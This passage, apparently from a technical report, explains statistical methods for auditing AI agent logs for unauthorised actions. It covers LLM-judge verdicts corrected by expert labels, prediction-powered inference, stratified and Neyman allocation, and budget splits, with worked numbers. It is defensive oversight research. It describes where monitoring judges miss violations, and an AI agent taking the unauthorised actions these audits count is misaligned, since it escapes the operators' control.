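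Step 2 takes the verdicts as fixed before the draw and uses the same fᵢ in both sums. An update to the judge can make the verdicts in the two sums inconsistent. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, points out that providers often change language models without notice. If an old version flagged 2% of the audited transcripts and a new one flags 3% of similar transcripts in the rest of the log, the estimate will be about one percentage point too high. The auditors should therefore use verdicts from a single run of the judge in both sums.

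The proof also needs a reference label for every transcript drawn. If experts give up on the longest transcripts, and those contain more violations than the others, the estimate will be too low. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) found that every method tested, including the plain average of the available labels, was biased when the missing labels depended on the outcome itself. *Sample survey theory and methods* describes a remedy for a similar problem in surveys. In 1946, Hansen and Hurwitz proposed mailing a questionnaire to a sample and then sending interviewers to a random subsample of those who had not replied. Similarly, if experts leave 100 of the 1,000 transcripts ungraded, auditors could pick 25 of those at random, pay whatever it takes to have them read in full, and count each one four times.

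### How much weight to give the judge

In the example audit, the judge flagged 35 transcripts, 21 of them wrongly, and missed 5 cases. The difference estimator corrects the judge's overall rate of 3.0% to 3.0% + (5 − 21)/1,000 = 1.4%, which overshoots the true rate of 1.685%. The audit alone gives an estimate of 1.9%.

The audit contained five more flagged transcripts than its fair share of 30. Since about 40% of flagged transcripts are true cases, those five raised the count of true cases by about two. The difference estimator subtracts all five, as if every flag were a true case. A tuned version subtracts only part of the surplus. It multiplies the judge's verdicts by a weight λ:

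p̂ = (1/n) Σ yᵢ + λ·[ (1/N) Σ fᵢ − (1/n) Σ fᵢ ]

The sums with 1/n run over the audit. Setting λ = 0 ignores the judge and λ = 1 gives the difference estimator. Any weight fixed before the draw keeps the estimate unbiased, because the two averages in the brackets are equal on average. The weight does affect the variance. Write σ²_y and σ²_f for the variances of the reference labels and the verdicts, and σ_yf for their covariance. Leaving aside the small finite population correction, the variance is

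[ σ²_y − 2λ·σ_yf + λ²·σ²_f ] / n

The variance is smallest at λ = σ_yf/σ²_f, the slope from regressing the reference labels on the verdicts. At that weight the variance is σ²_y(1 − ρ²)/n, where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and labels. An audit of n transcripts that uses this weight is as precise as a plain audit of n/(1 − ρ²) transcripts.

In the running example:

- σ²_y = 0.01685 × 0.98315 = 0.01657
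- σ²_f = 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0291
- σ_yf = 0.012 − 0.01685 × 0.03 = 0.01149
- λ = 0.01149/0.0291 = 0.395, and ρ² = 0.274

| Estimator with 1,000 audits | λ | Standard error | Plain audits of equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit alone | 0 | 0.41 points | 1,000 |
| Difference estimator | 1 | 0.48 points | 730 |
| Tuned estimator | 0.395 | 0.35 points | 1,380 |

Using the judge at full weight is worse than ignoring its verdicts. The plain audit estimates the frequency of 1,685 true cases, while the difference estimator estimates the frequency of 2,285 judge errors, which add more noise because they are more common. It follows from Song and colleagues' comparison of variances that using full weight helps only if the best weight is above one half, at least when the audit is a small part of the log.

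With a yes-or-no judge, the best weight is the share of true cases among flagged transcripts minus the share among unflagged ones, here 40% − 0.5% = 39.5%. A flag raises the expected number of cases in a transcript by 0.395, so each surplus flag should count as 0.395 of a case. Applied to the example audit, this weight gives 1.9% − 0.395 × 0.5% = 1.70%, the same as Tenenbein's estimator. The two match because a weight calculated from the audit itself equals a − b, which reduces the tuned formula algebraically to Tenenbein's q·a + (1 − q)·b.

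The gain is still modest because 1/(1 − ρ²) grows slowly at first. Each audit is worth 1.33 plain audits at a correlation of 0.5, about two at 0.7, and about five at 0.9. For this judge, the most effective way to raise the correlation is to reduce false alarms. If it flagged the same 1,200 true cases with 180 false alarms instead of 1,800, the 1,000 audits would be worth about 2,590 plain ones. Catching all 485 missed cases while keeping the 1,800 false alarms would make them worth about 1,900.

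For judges that return a score, a single weight may not be enough. A judge may rank transcripts well but give a danger score of 0.9 to transcripts of which only 40% are true cases. Van der Laan and van der Laan (2026), in *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*, recommend calibrating the scores first by replacing each one with an estimate of the average reference label at that score. Fitting a straight line from scores to labels gives the same precision as the tuned estimator in large samples. Isotonic calibration instead fits a curve that never falls as the score rises, and the paper proves that in large samples no other non-decreasing transformation of the scores gives a lower variance. A yes-or-no judge gains nothing from isotonic calibration over a straight line, since both turn its verdicts into the same two numbers, about 40% and 0.5%.

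### Prediction-powered inference

These estimators appear in many machine-learning papers as prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023. PPI combines a model's predictions on a large dataset with correct labels for a small part of it. A tuned version, PPI++, followed the same year.

Mozer sets the formulas side by side. PPI averages the predictions and adds a "rectifier", the average difference between label and prediction in the labelled data. This is the difference estimator that Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published in 1976. PPI++ matches the generalised regression estimator from survey statistics, where λ is a regression coefficient. Inference with PPI is valid however poor the predictions are, which is the defining property of what survey statisticians call model-assisted estimation. Researchers in the two fields derived the same estimators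 independently and still develop them largely separately.

Mozer also lists what PPI has added. The 2023 method can estimate averages and any other quantity that minimises an average convex loss, such as a quantile or a regression coefficient. An auditor could use it to estimate how the risk of an unauthorised action rises with the length of a run. PPI++ made the weight λ an explicit choice, whereas survey statisticians had mostly left it implicit in the regression. Cross-PPI handles models trained on the labelled data. PPI's software is also easier to use than the scattered packages for survey sampling.

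Survey researchers have long studied how to divide expert labels among groups of units and how to check whether errors differ between groups. Mozer warns that applying one pooled rectifier to two groups can bias a comparison between them, which matters when comparing agents. Van der Laan and van der Laan place PPI and PPI++ in a wider family, augmented inverse-probability weighting (AIPW), which also allows unequal audit probabilities.

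The published formulas differ slightly. The original PPI estimator averages the predictions over only the unlabelled units, while the difference estimator averages them over all units. With 1,000 audits in a log of 100,000, this choice changes the untuned standard error from 0.476 to 0.479 points.

### The log's rate and the agent's long-run rate

A more important difference between the two literatures is what they estimate. Survey sampling usually estimates the rate in a fixed population, here the 1.685% of these 100,000 transcripts. PPI treats the transcripts as draws from an endless supply and estimates the agent's long-run rate, which is the chance that a new run of the same kind contains an unauthorised action. The log's rate can differ from the long-run rate by chance. If the agent had performed the same tasks again, the log might have contained 1,640 or 1,720 true cases instead of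 1,685.

Both targets have the same estimate but different variances. Let S² be the variance of yᵢ − λfᵢ over the log. For the rate in the log, the variance is

(1 − n/N)·S²/n

This reaches zero once experts have graded everything. The long-run rate remains uncertain even then, because the log itself is a sample. Its variance has an extra term:

(1 − n/N)·S²/n + σ²_y/N

At the best weight, the second formula equals Tenenbein's p(1 − p)·[(1 − K)/n + K/N]. Mozer's formula for an audit drawn from the log has σ²_f instead of σ²_y in the last term. This is correct only when the two variances are equal, but the difference is negligible in a large log. If the audited transcripts come from a separate batch, the untuned variance is σ²_e/n + σ²_f/N, where σ²_e is the variance of the judge's errors.

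In the running example, the choice of target hardly matters, because the tuned standard error is 0.345 points for the log and 0.347 for the long run. But if the log held only 2,000 transcripts with the same proportions and experts graded 1,000 of them, the standard error would be 0.25 points for the log and 0.38 for the long run. A company reporting how many violations occurred last month needs the standard error for the log. A customer deciding whether to deploy the agent needs the long-run one, and must also assume that future tasks resemble past ones, which an audit of the log cannot establish.

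These formulas assume that the judge reads the whole log. *Two-phase random sampling* gives the textbook definition of double sampling, in which even the less expensive measurement is taken only on a large sample. If the judge reads only a sample, its average has its own sampling error, which also affects the estimate of the log's rate.

### Small audits and estimated weights

The best weight, 0.395, depends on quantities the auditors do not know. They usually estimate it from the audit, which loses no precision in large samples. "PPI++: Efficient Prediction-Powered Inference" accordingly states that its intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data".

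*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this fails in small samples. If there are too few labels to estimate the average well, there may also be too few to determine how far to trust the judge. The paper studies this problem using cross-fitting. The auditors split the audit at random into two halves, estimate λ on each half, apply it to the other half and average the two results. The estimate stays exactly unbiased because λ is never applied to the labels used to set it. For a very large log, the paper derives the exact variance of this estimator, a calculation that a 2020 textbook on survey sampling had called impossible for the general regression estimator.

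Their simplest result assumes that labels and predictions follow a normal distribution. Tuning then lowers the variance only if the absolute correlation between them exceeds 1/√(n − 2), or 1/√(n/2 − 2) with cross-fitting, where n is the number of labels. These thresholds are 0.24 and 0.35 for 20 labels, and 0.03 and 0.04 for 1,000. A judge whose verdicts are uncorrelated with the labels raises the cross-fitted variance by 11% with 20 labels and by 0.2% with 1,000. A weak judge therefore neither harms nor helps a large audit much. With a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 audits are only as precise as 1,010 would be without the judge.

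Rare behaviour requires larger audits than this rule suggests. The judge in the running example has a correlation of 0.52, so the rule for normal data would require only 12 audits, but the general formula of Mani and colleagues puts the break-even point at about 225. With 100 audits, the cross-fitted variance is 34% higher than if the auditors had ignored the judge. Such an audit contains about three flagged transcripts on average, which is hardly enough to estimate how much weight to give a flag. With 1,000 audits, the standard error is 0.36 points, and the estimate is as precise as one from about 1,270 audits without the judge, instead of 1,380.

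Estimating λ from the whole audit at once avoids the loss from splitting but creates other problems, including bias. Mani and colleagues analyse a version that divides the audit's covariance by the known variance of the verdicts, and their formula gives a bias of −0.04 points with 1,000 audited transcripts and −0.37 points with 100. Tenenbein's estimator is safer because, with a yes-or-no judge, it is biased only when an audit contains no flagged or no unflagged transcripts. An audit of 100 has a 4.8% chance of containing no flagged ones. Erdem sets the missing share to zero in such cases, which would lower the estimate by 0.06 points on average.

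The other problem is that the usual standard error overstates precision because it treats the estimated weight as known. It comes out below the plain audit's standard error even when the judge is worthless. Mani and colleagues tested this on protein data with predictions that had a correlation of 0.81 with the truth. With 20 labels, the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Cross-fitted intervals were wider and did about as well as those from labels alone.

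Auditors with few labels can also choose the weight in advance, using an earlier audit or a guess. The estimate then remains exactly unbiased, and the ordinary standard error needs no adjustment. The guess can be rough. In the running example, any weight between 0 and 0.79 gives a smaller standard error than ignoring the judge, and a weight of 0.5 gives 0.351 points, compared with 0.347 at the best weight.

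### Judges tuned on the audited transcripts

A more serious error is to improve the judge using the same labels that will later correct its verdicts. Suppose the auditors rewrite the judge's prompt until it makes no mistakes on the 1,000 audited transcripts. The average error in the audit is now zero, so the difference estimator returns the judge's count for the whole log unchanged. If the new prompt fits only the audited cases and still flags 3.0% of the log, the estimate is 3.0%, with a calculated standard error close to zero. The estimator is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased, because the judge's verdict on a transcript now depends on whether that transcript was audited.

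Song and colleagues call this double-dipping. Using satellite-based predictions of house prices, they found that reusing the training data for inference made the confidence intervals too narrow, so they missed the true value too often. Erdem warned of the same danger in land surveys in 1984. The fallible classifications should be complete before anyone collects the ground truth, because adjusting them to match it would exaggerate their accuracy.

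Sample splitting solves this problem too. The auditors randomly split the 1,000 labelled transcripts in half. They tune one copy of the judge on the first half, run it on the log and correct its count with the second half. They then tune a fresh copy on the second half, run it on the log, correct its count with the first half, and average the two estimates. The second run over the log adds $5,000 to an audit that costs $50,000.

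The split is harder to enforce on people than on software, because an engineer who has read the mistakes in both halves cannot forget one half while writing a prompt for the other. It is easier to develop the prompt on hand-picked transcripts, freeze it, run the judge on the whole log and only then draw the audit. A hand-picked transcript that later turns up in the audit does no harm, because its verdict was fixed before the draw.

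## Auditing some groups of transcripts more heavily

The audits described so far give every transcript the same chance of selection. In the running example, an audit of 1,000 would contain about 30 flagged and 970 unflagged transcripts. A flagged transcript is a true case 40% of the time, so the expert's verdict on it is hard to predict, whereas 199 of every 200 unflagged transcripts are clean. Auditors can therefore get a more precise estimate from the same 1,000 verdicts by auditing flagged transcripts at a higher rate. The estimate stays unbiased if they weight the results to account for the rates they used.

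### Drawing a stratified audit

A stratum is a group of transcripts that the auditors define before the draw. A stratified audit takes four steps:

1. Put every transcript in exactly one stratum, using information that exists for the whole log, such as the judge's verdict, its confidence, the transcript's length, the type of task or the tools the agent called.
2. Decide how many transcripts to audit in each stratum. With nₕ audits among the Nₕ transcripts of stratum h, each transcript has an audit probability of nₕ/Nₕ.
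3. Draw the transcripts at random within each stratum and have experts label all of them.
4. Multiply the share of true cases found in each stratum by that stratum's share of the log, and add up the results.

Write Wₕ = Nₕ/N for a stratum's share of the log and ȳₕ for the share of true cases among its audited transcripts. The stratified estimator is then

p̂ = Σ Wₕ·ȳₕ

This is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator with πᵢ = nₕ/Nₕ. When the strata are the judge's two verdicts, it is also Tenenbein's estimator, except that the auditors choose how many flagged transcripts to audit instead of leaving it to chance. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the estimator is unbiased for any strata and any division of the audits, provided every stratum gets at least one audit. Badly chosen strata reduce precision but do not cause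 bias.

Each transcript must stay in the stratum it was in when the sample was drawn. If an expert finds a flagged transcript harmless, the auditors must still count it in the flagged stratum, because it was selected with that stratum's sampling probability.

The variance is

Σ Wₕ²·(1 − nₕ/Nₕ)·Sₕ²/nₕ

where Sₕ is the standard deviation of the reference labels in stratum h. For yes-or-no labels with a true rate of pₕ, this is very nearly √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)).

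### Neyman allocation

Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, worked out how to divide a fixed number of audits so that this variance is as small as possible. Leaving aside the finite population correction, a stratum contributes Wₕ²Sₕ²/nₕ to the variance, and one more audit there lowers the contribution by about Wₕ²Sₕ²/nₕ². If that reduction were larger in one stratum than in another, moving an audit to it would help. At the best division the reductions are all equal, so each stratum gets audits in proportion to its size times its standard deviation:

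nₕ = n·NₕSₕ / Σ NₖSₖ

In the running example:

- Flagged: 3,000 × √(0.4 × 0.6) = 3,000 × 0.490 = 1,470
- Unflagged: 97,000 × √(0.005 × 0.995) = 97,000 × 0.0705 = 6,842

The flagged stratum therefore gets 1,470/8,312 of the audits, or 177 out of 1,000, and the unflagged stratum gets 823.

| Division of 1,000 audits | Flagged | Unflagged | Standard error | Plain audits of equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
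| No strata | about 30 | about 970 | 0.41 points | 1,000 |
| Proportional to size | 30 | 970 | 0.35 points | 1,380 |
| Neyman | 177 | 823 | 0.26 points | 2,400 |
| Even split | 500 | 500 | 0.31 points | 1,690 |
| Mostly flagged | 900 | 100 | 0.69 points | 350 |

Proportional allocation lowers the variance by 27%, about as much as the tuned estimator did after a simple random draw. Neyman allocation removes a further 31% of the original variance. In Neyman's formulas, this second gain is proportional to Σ Wₕ(Sₕ − S̄)², where S̄ is the average standard deviation weighted by stratum size. If the labels are equally variable in every stratum, proportional allocation is already the best allocation.

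This explains why the reported gains differ so much. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, studied two strata in which expert ratings vary equally but the judge predicts them better in one than in the other. Unequal auditing reduced the number of human reviews by up to 12.9% when the judge explained 80% of the variance in one stratum and 10% in the other. The reduction was barely 2% when the judge explained 60% and 30%. In the first case, the standard deviation left after using the judge's ratings was 2.1 times as large in one stratum as in the other. In the running example the ratio is 7, and Neyman allocation needs 43% fewer audits than proportional allocation for the same precision.

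The auditors do not need to find the exact optimum, because auditing anywhere from 100 to 300 flagged transcripts gives a standard error of about 0.27 points or less. But if more than about 710 of the 1,000 audits go to flagged transcripts, the result is less precise than a plain random audit that ignores the judge. In one of Kim's examples, a poor division required 195 human reviews to match the precision of 94 reviews that were divided well.

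An allocation designed for one question can also be less precise than proportional allocation for another. Suppose the auditors use the same 177 and 823 transcripts to estimate how often the agent completes its task, and the success rate is 50% in both strata. The standard error is 1.69 percentage points, compared with 1.58 under proportional allocation. Neyman advised proportional allocation when surveyors don't know the questions before drawing the sample, since a wrong adjustment can increase the variance.

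### Why most audits go to unflagged transcripts

Under Neyman allocation, a flagged transcript has a 5.9% chance of being audited and an unflagged one has a 0.85% chance. The unflagged stratum still gets most of the audits because it is 32 times as large. Each audited flagged transcript has a weight of 17, meaning it represents 17 transcripts in the log, and each audited unflagged one has a weight of 118.

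A typical audit would find 71 true cases among the 177 flagged transcripts and 4 among the 823 unflagged ones, giving an estimate of 0.03 × 71/177 + 0.97 × 4/823 = 1.67%. One more true case among the flagged transcripts would raise the estimate by 0.017 percentage points, while one more among the unflagged transcripts would raise it by 0.118. Even with 823 audits, the unflagged stratum accounts for 82% of the estimate's variance.

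Experts may resent this, since they will find nothing in about 819 of the 823 transcripts they read from the unflagged stratum, at a cost of $41,000. But those clean verdicts are the only evidence that the judge missed about 500 cases rather than 5,000.

Auditing only flagged transcripts provides no information about the 485 cases the judge missed. It can also make the estimate look deceptively precise. If all 1,000 audits went to the flagged stratum, the estimate would be 1.2% with a standard error of only 0.04 points, and the interval, from 1.1% to 1.3%, would exclude the true rate. Giving flagged transcripts more than half of the audits would make sense only if the judge had missed fewer than about 22 cases in the whole log.

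Neyman thought it was often unwise to skip strata where the people of interest are rare. In a survey of the Polish working class, workers might make up 60% of the people in one stratum and 5% in another, but the second stratum could contain as many workers in total, and their family conditions could be very different. Violations that a judge misses may likewise differ in kind from the ones it catches.

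Finer strata can help find the cases that judges miss. Earlier evidence suggested that judges miss more in long transcripts. Suppose that 20,000 of the unflagged transcripts are long and contain 385 of the missed cases, while the other 77,000 contain 100. With three strata, Neyman allocation assigns 210 audits to flagged transcripts, 393 to long unflagged ones and 397 to short unflagged ones. The standard error falls to 0.22 percentage points, which simple random sampling would need about 3,400 audits to match.

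All these standard errors use the true rates. In a real audit, an estimate that depends on four unflagged cases has an unreliable standard error, and there is a 1.6% chance of finding none. Even rarer behaviour needs other methods.

### Audit probabilities that vary by transcript

Strata become unwieldy when several features matter at once, as in the earlier example with 48 cells. The auditors can instead give each transcript its own audit probability πᵢ and use a separate random number to decide whether to audit it. The number of audits then varies by chance. If the expected number is 1,000, the actual number would typically differ by about 31, which changes the cost by about $1,550.

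The AIPW estimator handles such designs. Let mᵢ be a prediction of the reference label for transcript i, from the judge or from a statistical model that uses the judge's verdict and other features. With Iᵢ = 1 for audited transcripts and 0 for the rest, and the sum running over the whole log:

p̂ = (1/N) Σ [ mᵢ + (Iᵢ/πᵢ)(yᵢ − mᵢ) ]

Every transcript contributes its prediction mᵢ. Each audited transcript also contributes its prediction error, multiplied by 1/πᵢ to account for the errors in unaudited transcripts. The estimator is essentially the difference estimator when all audit probabilities are equal, and it is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator when every mᵢ is zero.

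The estimator is unbiased for the same reason as those two. Over repeated draws Iᵢ/πᵢ averages 1, so each term in the brackets averages mᵢ + (yᵢ − mᵢ) = yᵢ, even if the prediction model is wrong. Statisticians call the estimator doubly robust because in ordinary missing-data problems it works if either the predictions or the probabilities of observation are correct. Kim points out that evaluators set the audit probabilities themselves, so those are always correct.

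Like the tuned weight λ, the prediction for a transcript must not depend on that transcript's own label. Ameur and colleagues ensure this by cross-fitting.

Bad predictions do reduce precision. With independent draws, the variance is

(1/N²) Σ (1/πᵢ − 1)(yᵢ − mᵢ)²

Suppose the auditors use the Neyman probabilities of 5.9% for flagged transcripts and 0.85% for unflagged ones. If they predict 0.4 for the flagged transcripts and 0.005 for the rest, the standard error is 0.26 points, as in the stratified audit. If they use the raw verdicts, 1 and 0, as predictions, it is 0.29 points. If a programming error swaps 0.4 and 0.005, the estimates still centre on 1.685%, but their standard error is 1.36 points.

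Predictions can also make an estimate more precise if the judge's scores vary within a stratum. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) derives Neyman allocation for this setting too, where every unit has a machine score and humans code a sample.

### Minimum audit probabilities

When πᵢ is very small, the factor 1/πᵢ can produce large errors. Suppose the auditors give each of the 50,000 transcripts that look safest a 1 in 10,000 chance of being audited, so they expect to check about five, and suppose 40 of the 50,000 are missed cases. In 249 audits out of 250, the experts will find none of the 40, and the estimate will be slightly low. In the remaining audit, they will usually find one, which counts as 10,000 transcripts and adds 10 percentage points to the estimated rate. The estimator is unbiased only because these errors balance out over many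 repetitions, so unbiasedness doesn't protect someone who runs a single audit from a large error.

These 40 cases alone contribute a standard error of 0.63 points. In most audits, the calculated standard error would not include this contribution because nobody would have found any of the cases. Raising the minimum probability to 0.4% requires auditing about 195 more transcripts but cuts the contribution to 0.10 points.

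Liu and colleagues ran into this problem when estimating how often language models answer exam questions correctly. They first adapted an existing method that sets each question's selection probability by how uncertain a smaller model is about the answer. It did no better than uniform random sampling with either of the two uncertainty measures they tried. Some questions on which the smaller model was confident were hard for the larger model, and the huge weights on those questions dominated the estimate. Grouping the questions into five strata and sampling uniformly within each one worked better.

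Ameur and colleagues build a minimum into Neyman's rule:

πᵢ = min{ 1, max{ π_min, λσᵢ } }

Here σᵢ = √(mᵢ(1 − mᵢ)) is the predicted standard deviation of the label, and λ is a constant that the auditors adjust until the expected number of audits fits the budget. Between the two limits, the rule is Neyman allocation. The minimum also ensures that a transcript can still be audited when its prediction is exactly zero.

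### Learning the standard deviations from a pilot

Neyman allocation depends on each group's standard deviation, which is unknown before the audit. Neyman suggested a preliminary enquiry to estimate these values. For agent logs, this means auditing a first wave of transcripts sampled with known probabilities, then using the results to decide how heavily to sample each group in a second wave.

Ameur and colleagues simulated such a design 500 times at each of three log sizes. They compared its variance with that of an oracle allocation, which uses the true standard deviations.

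| Transcripts | Two-wave variance relative to the oracle |
|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1.076 |
| 100,000 | 1.038 |
| 500,000 | 1.018 |

Equal audit probabilities gave a ratio of 1.077, so the pilot barely reduced the variance at 20,000 transcripts. Even perfect knowledge would have reduced it by only about 7%. In the running example, equal probabilities with the same predictions have a variance about 74% above the oracle's, so a pilot could reduce it much more.

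A small pilot can mislead when cases are rare. Ten audits in the unflagged stratum would find no cases 95% of the time. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and Neyman's formula would give the 97,000 unflagged transcripts no further audits. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, prevent this by adding half a case to the count and one transcript to the size of each pilot sample. Zero cases in ten then becomes 0.5/11, or 4.5%. That is nine times the true rate in the example, but overestimating the rate is safer here than underestimating it. If the pilot also finds four cases among ten flagged transcripts, the second wave contains 66 flagged and 914 unflagged transcripts, and the final standard error is about 0.29 percentage points.

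The auditors cannot simply pool the two waves within each stratum, because the pilot's results influence the size of the second wave. A pilot that happens to find many cases leads to a larger second wave, which dilutes the high result, while a low result keeps more of its weight. Choi and colleagues avoid this bias by counting pilot transcripts only as themselves. If the pilot finds X cases among m transcripts in a stratum of Nₕ, and the second wave finds a share ȳ₂ in the remainder, the estimated rate for the stratum is

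[ X + (Nₕ − m)·ȳ₂ ] / Nₕ

Once the pilot is complete, the size of the second wave is fixed and its sample is random, so the second term is unbiased for the remaining transcripts. However, pilot labels add almost nothing to precision in a large log. A pilot of 100 in each stratum would leave only 800 effective audits out of 1,000. Even if those were allocated perfectly, the standard error would be 0.29 points, no better than with the pilot of ten. An earlier audit of a similar agent could provide the standard deviations without a pilot.

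*TS-Neyman* (2026) treats allocation as a sequential decision problem, since the same labels serve to estimate both the standard deviations and the rate.

### Auditing where the judge is likely to be wrong

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derived a rule for individual transcripts that starts from the judge's errors. Let u(x) be the average squared difference between the judge's score and the reference label for transcripts with features x. The best audit probability is

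π(x) = min{ γ√u(x), 1 }

so the auditors select transcripts in proportion to the judge's expected root-mean-square error, and above a certain threshold they audit every one. The constant γ depends on the relative costs of the judge and the experts, which also determine the total size of the audit.

In the running example, the judge is wrong about 60% of flagged transcripts and 0.5% of unflagged ones. The square roots of these error rates are 0.775 and 0.071, so the rule assigns 253 of 1,000 audits to flagged transcripts and 747 to unflagged ones. If the auditors first replace the judge's verdicts with the rates 0.4 for flagged transcripts and 0.005 for unflagged ones, the expected squared error in each group equals the variance of its labels, and the rule gives the Neyman allocation of 177 flagged and 823 unflagged.

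In practice u(x) is unknown. If the judge gives a probability g that a transcript contains a violation, Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest u = g(1 − g), which is correct only if the probabilities match the actual rates. If the judge is overconfident, experts audit too few of the transcripts it misjudges. Suppose the judge correctly gives flagged transcripts a probability of 40% but gives unflagged ones 0.01% instead of the true 0.5%. The rule then assigns only 398 audits to unflagged transcripts, and the standard error is 0.35 points, no better than proportional allocation. If the judge gives unflagged transcripts 0.001%, they get 173 audits and the standard error is 0.52 points, worse than a plain audit.

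Angelopoulos and colleagues also show that, for yes-or-no labels and verdicts, wrong probabilities raise the variance per transcript by no more than the average increase in 1/π over the ideal rule. Setting probabilities too low can therefore increase the variance greatly, while setting them too high mainly wastes audits.

Their experiments show that u(x) is hard to estimate well. On a comparison of answers from two chatbots, the active rule reached a root-mean-square error of 0.05 with about 40% of the budget needed without the cheap judge. But a single fixed audit rate achieved most of this gain, and the active rule was also only slightly better on a second dataset, in which people checked whether answers were correct and supported by a document. An oracle rule given the judge's true errors often did much better than either method.

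Auditors can limit this risk by mixing uniform and active sampling. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, choose the mixture according to the quality of the uncertainty scores, so that the estimate is never less precise than under uniform sampling. With the judge that gives unflagged transcripts a probability of 0.001%, even a crude mixture that assigns half the audits in proportion to stratum size and half by the active rule would reduce the standard error from 0.52 to 0.29 points. No transcript would count for more than twice its weight in a plain audit.

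### Tests of different strata

Using confidence only to sort transcripts into strata is safer than turning it into audit probabilities. Choi and colleagues tested this on 8,000 exam questions that GPT-5.5 had answered, 80.5% of them correctly. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence and simulated 5,000 audits for each design. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.46 percentage points under proportional allocation and 2.41 under Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations. A plain random sample would have an error of about 2.8 points.

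Splitting the labels evenly between strata raised the error to 4.56 points. Most answers had similar confidence, so an even split put many labels in small strata that hardly affected the total. The estimates remained unbiased in every design, although stated confidence was often far too high. On a second set of questions, which included images, one model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 59.6 points.

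Liu and colleagues measured uncertainty by having a smaller model answer each question ten times and checking how much the answers differed in meaning. With their strata and allocation, they needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than uniform sampling for the same precision on four benchmarks. On one of these, the mean squared error was 91% of uniform sampling's with proportional allocation and 84% with their approximate Neyman rule. It would have been 83% if they had allocated using the true standard deviations.

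Their rule adds 0.75 to each estimated standard deviation so that no stratum gets too few labels. This suits exam questions, but the standard deviation of a yes-or-no label never exceeds about 0.5, so adding 0.75 pulls the allocation strongly towards proportional. In the running example, the rule would assign only 45 audits to flagged transcripts, which would raise the standard error from 0.26 to 0.31 points.

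Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues, in *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, tested which features best predicted the errors of three language models that judged how relevant documents were to search queries. The label the model assigned was the best single predictor for all three models on all three collections. It predicted errors better than the probability of that label or perplexity, a measure of how improbable the output was under the model. This supports starting with the judge's verdict, which every judged transcript already has.

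Merlo and colleagues counted the human labels needed to estimate a model's average error to within 0.05. Strata based on the assigned label alone reduced that number by 12% to 76% compared with simple random sampling. Adding the label's probability reduced it by up to 86%, from 824 labels to 115. Adding perplexity with only two strata made almost no difference in one case and required slightly more labels than simple random sampling in another. The largest reductions may be overstated, because the simulated audits stopped as soon as the calculated interval was narrow enough, and a stratum with no errors found so far adds nothing to its width.

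More strata did not always help. Liu and colleagues got their best average result with five strata and did worse with two, three or eight. In one setting, Merlo and colleagues needed 818 labels with five strata and 879 with seven. They averaged over only ten simulated audits per setting, so part of this difference may be chance.

Strata that work well for estimating a rate may not work well for other statistics. When Merlo and colleagues estimated Cohen's kappa on a collection with over 85% of the documents in one stratum, one model required 3,025 labels with two strata but only 1,298 with simple random sampling. The running example is also uneven, with 97% of the transcripts in one stratum.

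## How many transcripts to judge and how many to audit

In the plans so far, the judge read all 100,000 transcripts before the auditors drew their sample. That cost $5,000, as much as 100 expert audits. The auditors could instead have the judge read a random part of the log and spend the savings on more expert audits. They would then have to choose both how many transcripts to judge and how many of those to audit.

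### The best constant audit rate

Angelopoulos and colleagues worked out the best split between judging and auditing when every judged transcript has the same probability π of being audited. Let T be the number of transcripts judged, c_J the cost of a verdict, c_A the cost of an audit and B the budget. Let D be the average squared difference between the judge's prediction and the reference label, and σ²_y the variance of the labels.

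1. Judging T transcripts and auditing a share π of them costs T(c_J + πc_A), so the budget allows T = B/(c_J + πc_A).
2. The variance of the difference estimator is (σ²_y − D + D/π)/T.
3. Substituting for T gives (c_J + πc_A)(σ²_y − D + D/π)/B.
4. Only two terms of this product depend on π. One is πc_A(σ²_y − D), which grows with π, and the other is c_J·D/π, which shrinks.
5. Their sum is smallest where the two are equal, which gives

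π = √[ (c_J/c_A) · D/(σ²_y − D) ]

The best audit rate falls as the judge gets better or cheaper. Because it depends on the square root of the judge's price, making verdicts four times cheaper only halves the best audit rate. The variance in step 2 is for estimating the agent's long-run rate. The variance for the rate in the log is smaller by σ²_y/N under every plan, so the best plan is the same.

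The formula gives a rate below 1 only if

D < σ²_y · c_A/(c_A + c_J)

Otherwise the best plan is to audit every transcript drawn, which makes the judge's verdicts useless.

This condition is too lenient as a test of whether to run the judge at all, because it assumes that auditors who audit everything still pay for verdicts. In their simulations, Angelopoulos and colleagues compare their plans with a plain audit that has no judge costs. By that standard, the judge is worth running only if √(c_A·D) + √(c_J(σ²_y − D)) is less than √(c_A·σ²_y). If the predictions are calibrated, so that D = σ²_y(1 − ρ²), this simplifies to

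c_J/c_A < (1 − s)/(1 + s), where s = √(1 − ρ²)

When auditing a transcript costs 1,000 times as much as getting a judge's verdict on it, judging is worthwhile if the correlation between verdicts and audit results is above about 0.06, provided the audit sample is large enough to estimate the weights well.

### Splitting $55,000

In the running example, the raw verdicts fail the condition. The judge is wrong about 2,285 transcripts, so D is 0.0229, while σ²_y is only 0.0166. The verdicts become useful once the auditors replace them with probabilities, 0.40 for a flagged transcript and 0.005 for an unflagged one. D then falls to 0.0120, and the best audit rate is

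√(0.001 × 0.01203/0.00454) = 5.1%

With $55,000, the auditors can judge about 21,000 transcripts and audit 1,080 of them.

| Transcripts judged | Spent on the judge | Transcripts audited | Standard error, long-run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1,100 | 0.388 points |
| 5,000 | $250 | 1,095 | 0.345 points |
| 21,000 | $1,050 | 1,080 | 0.337 points |
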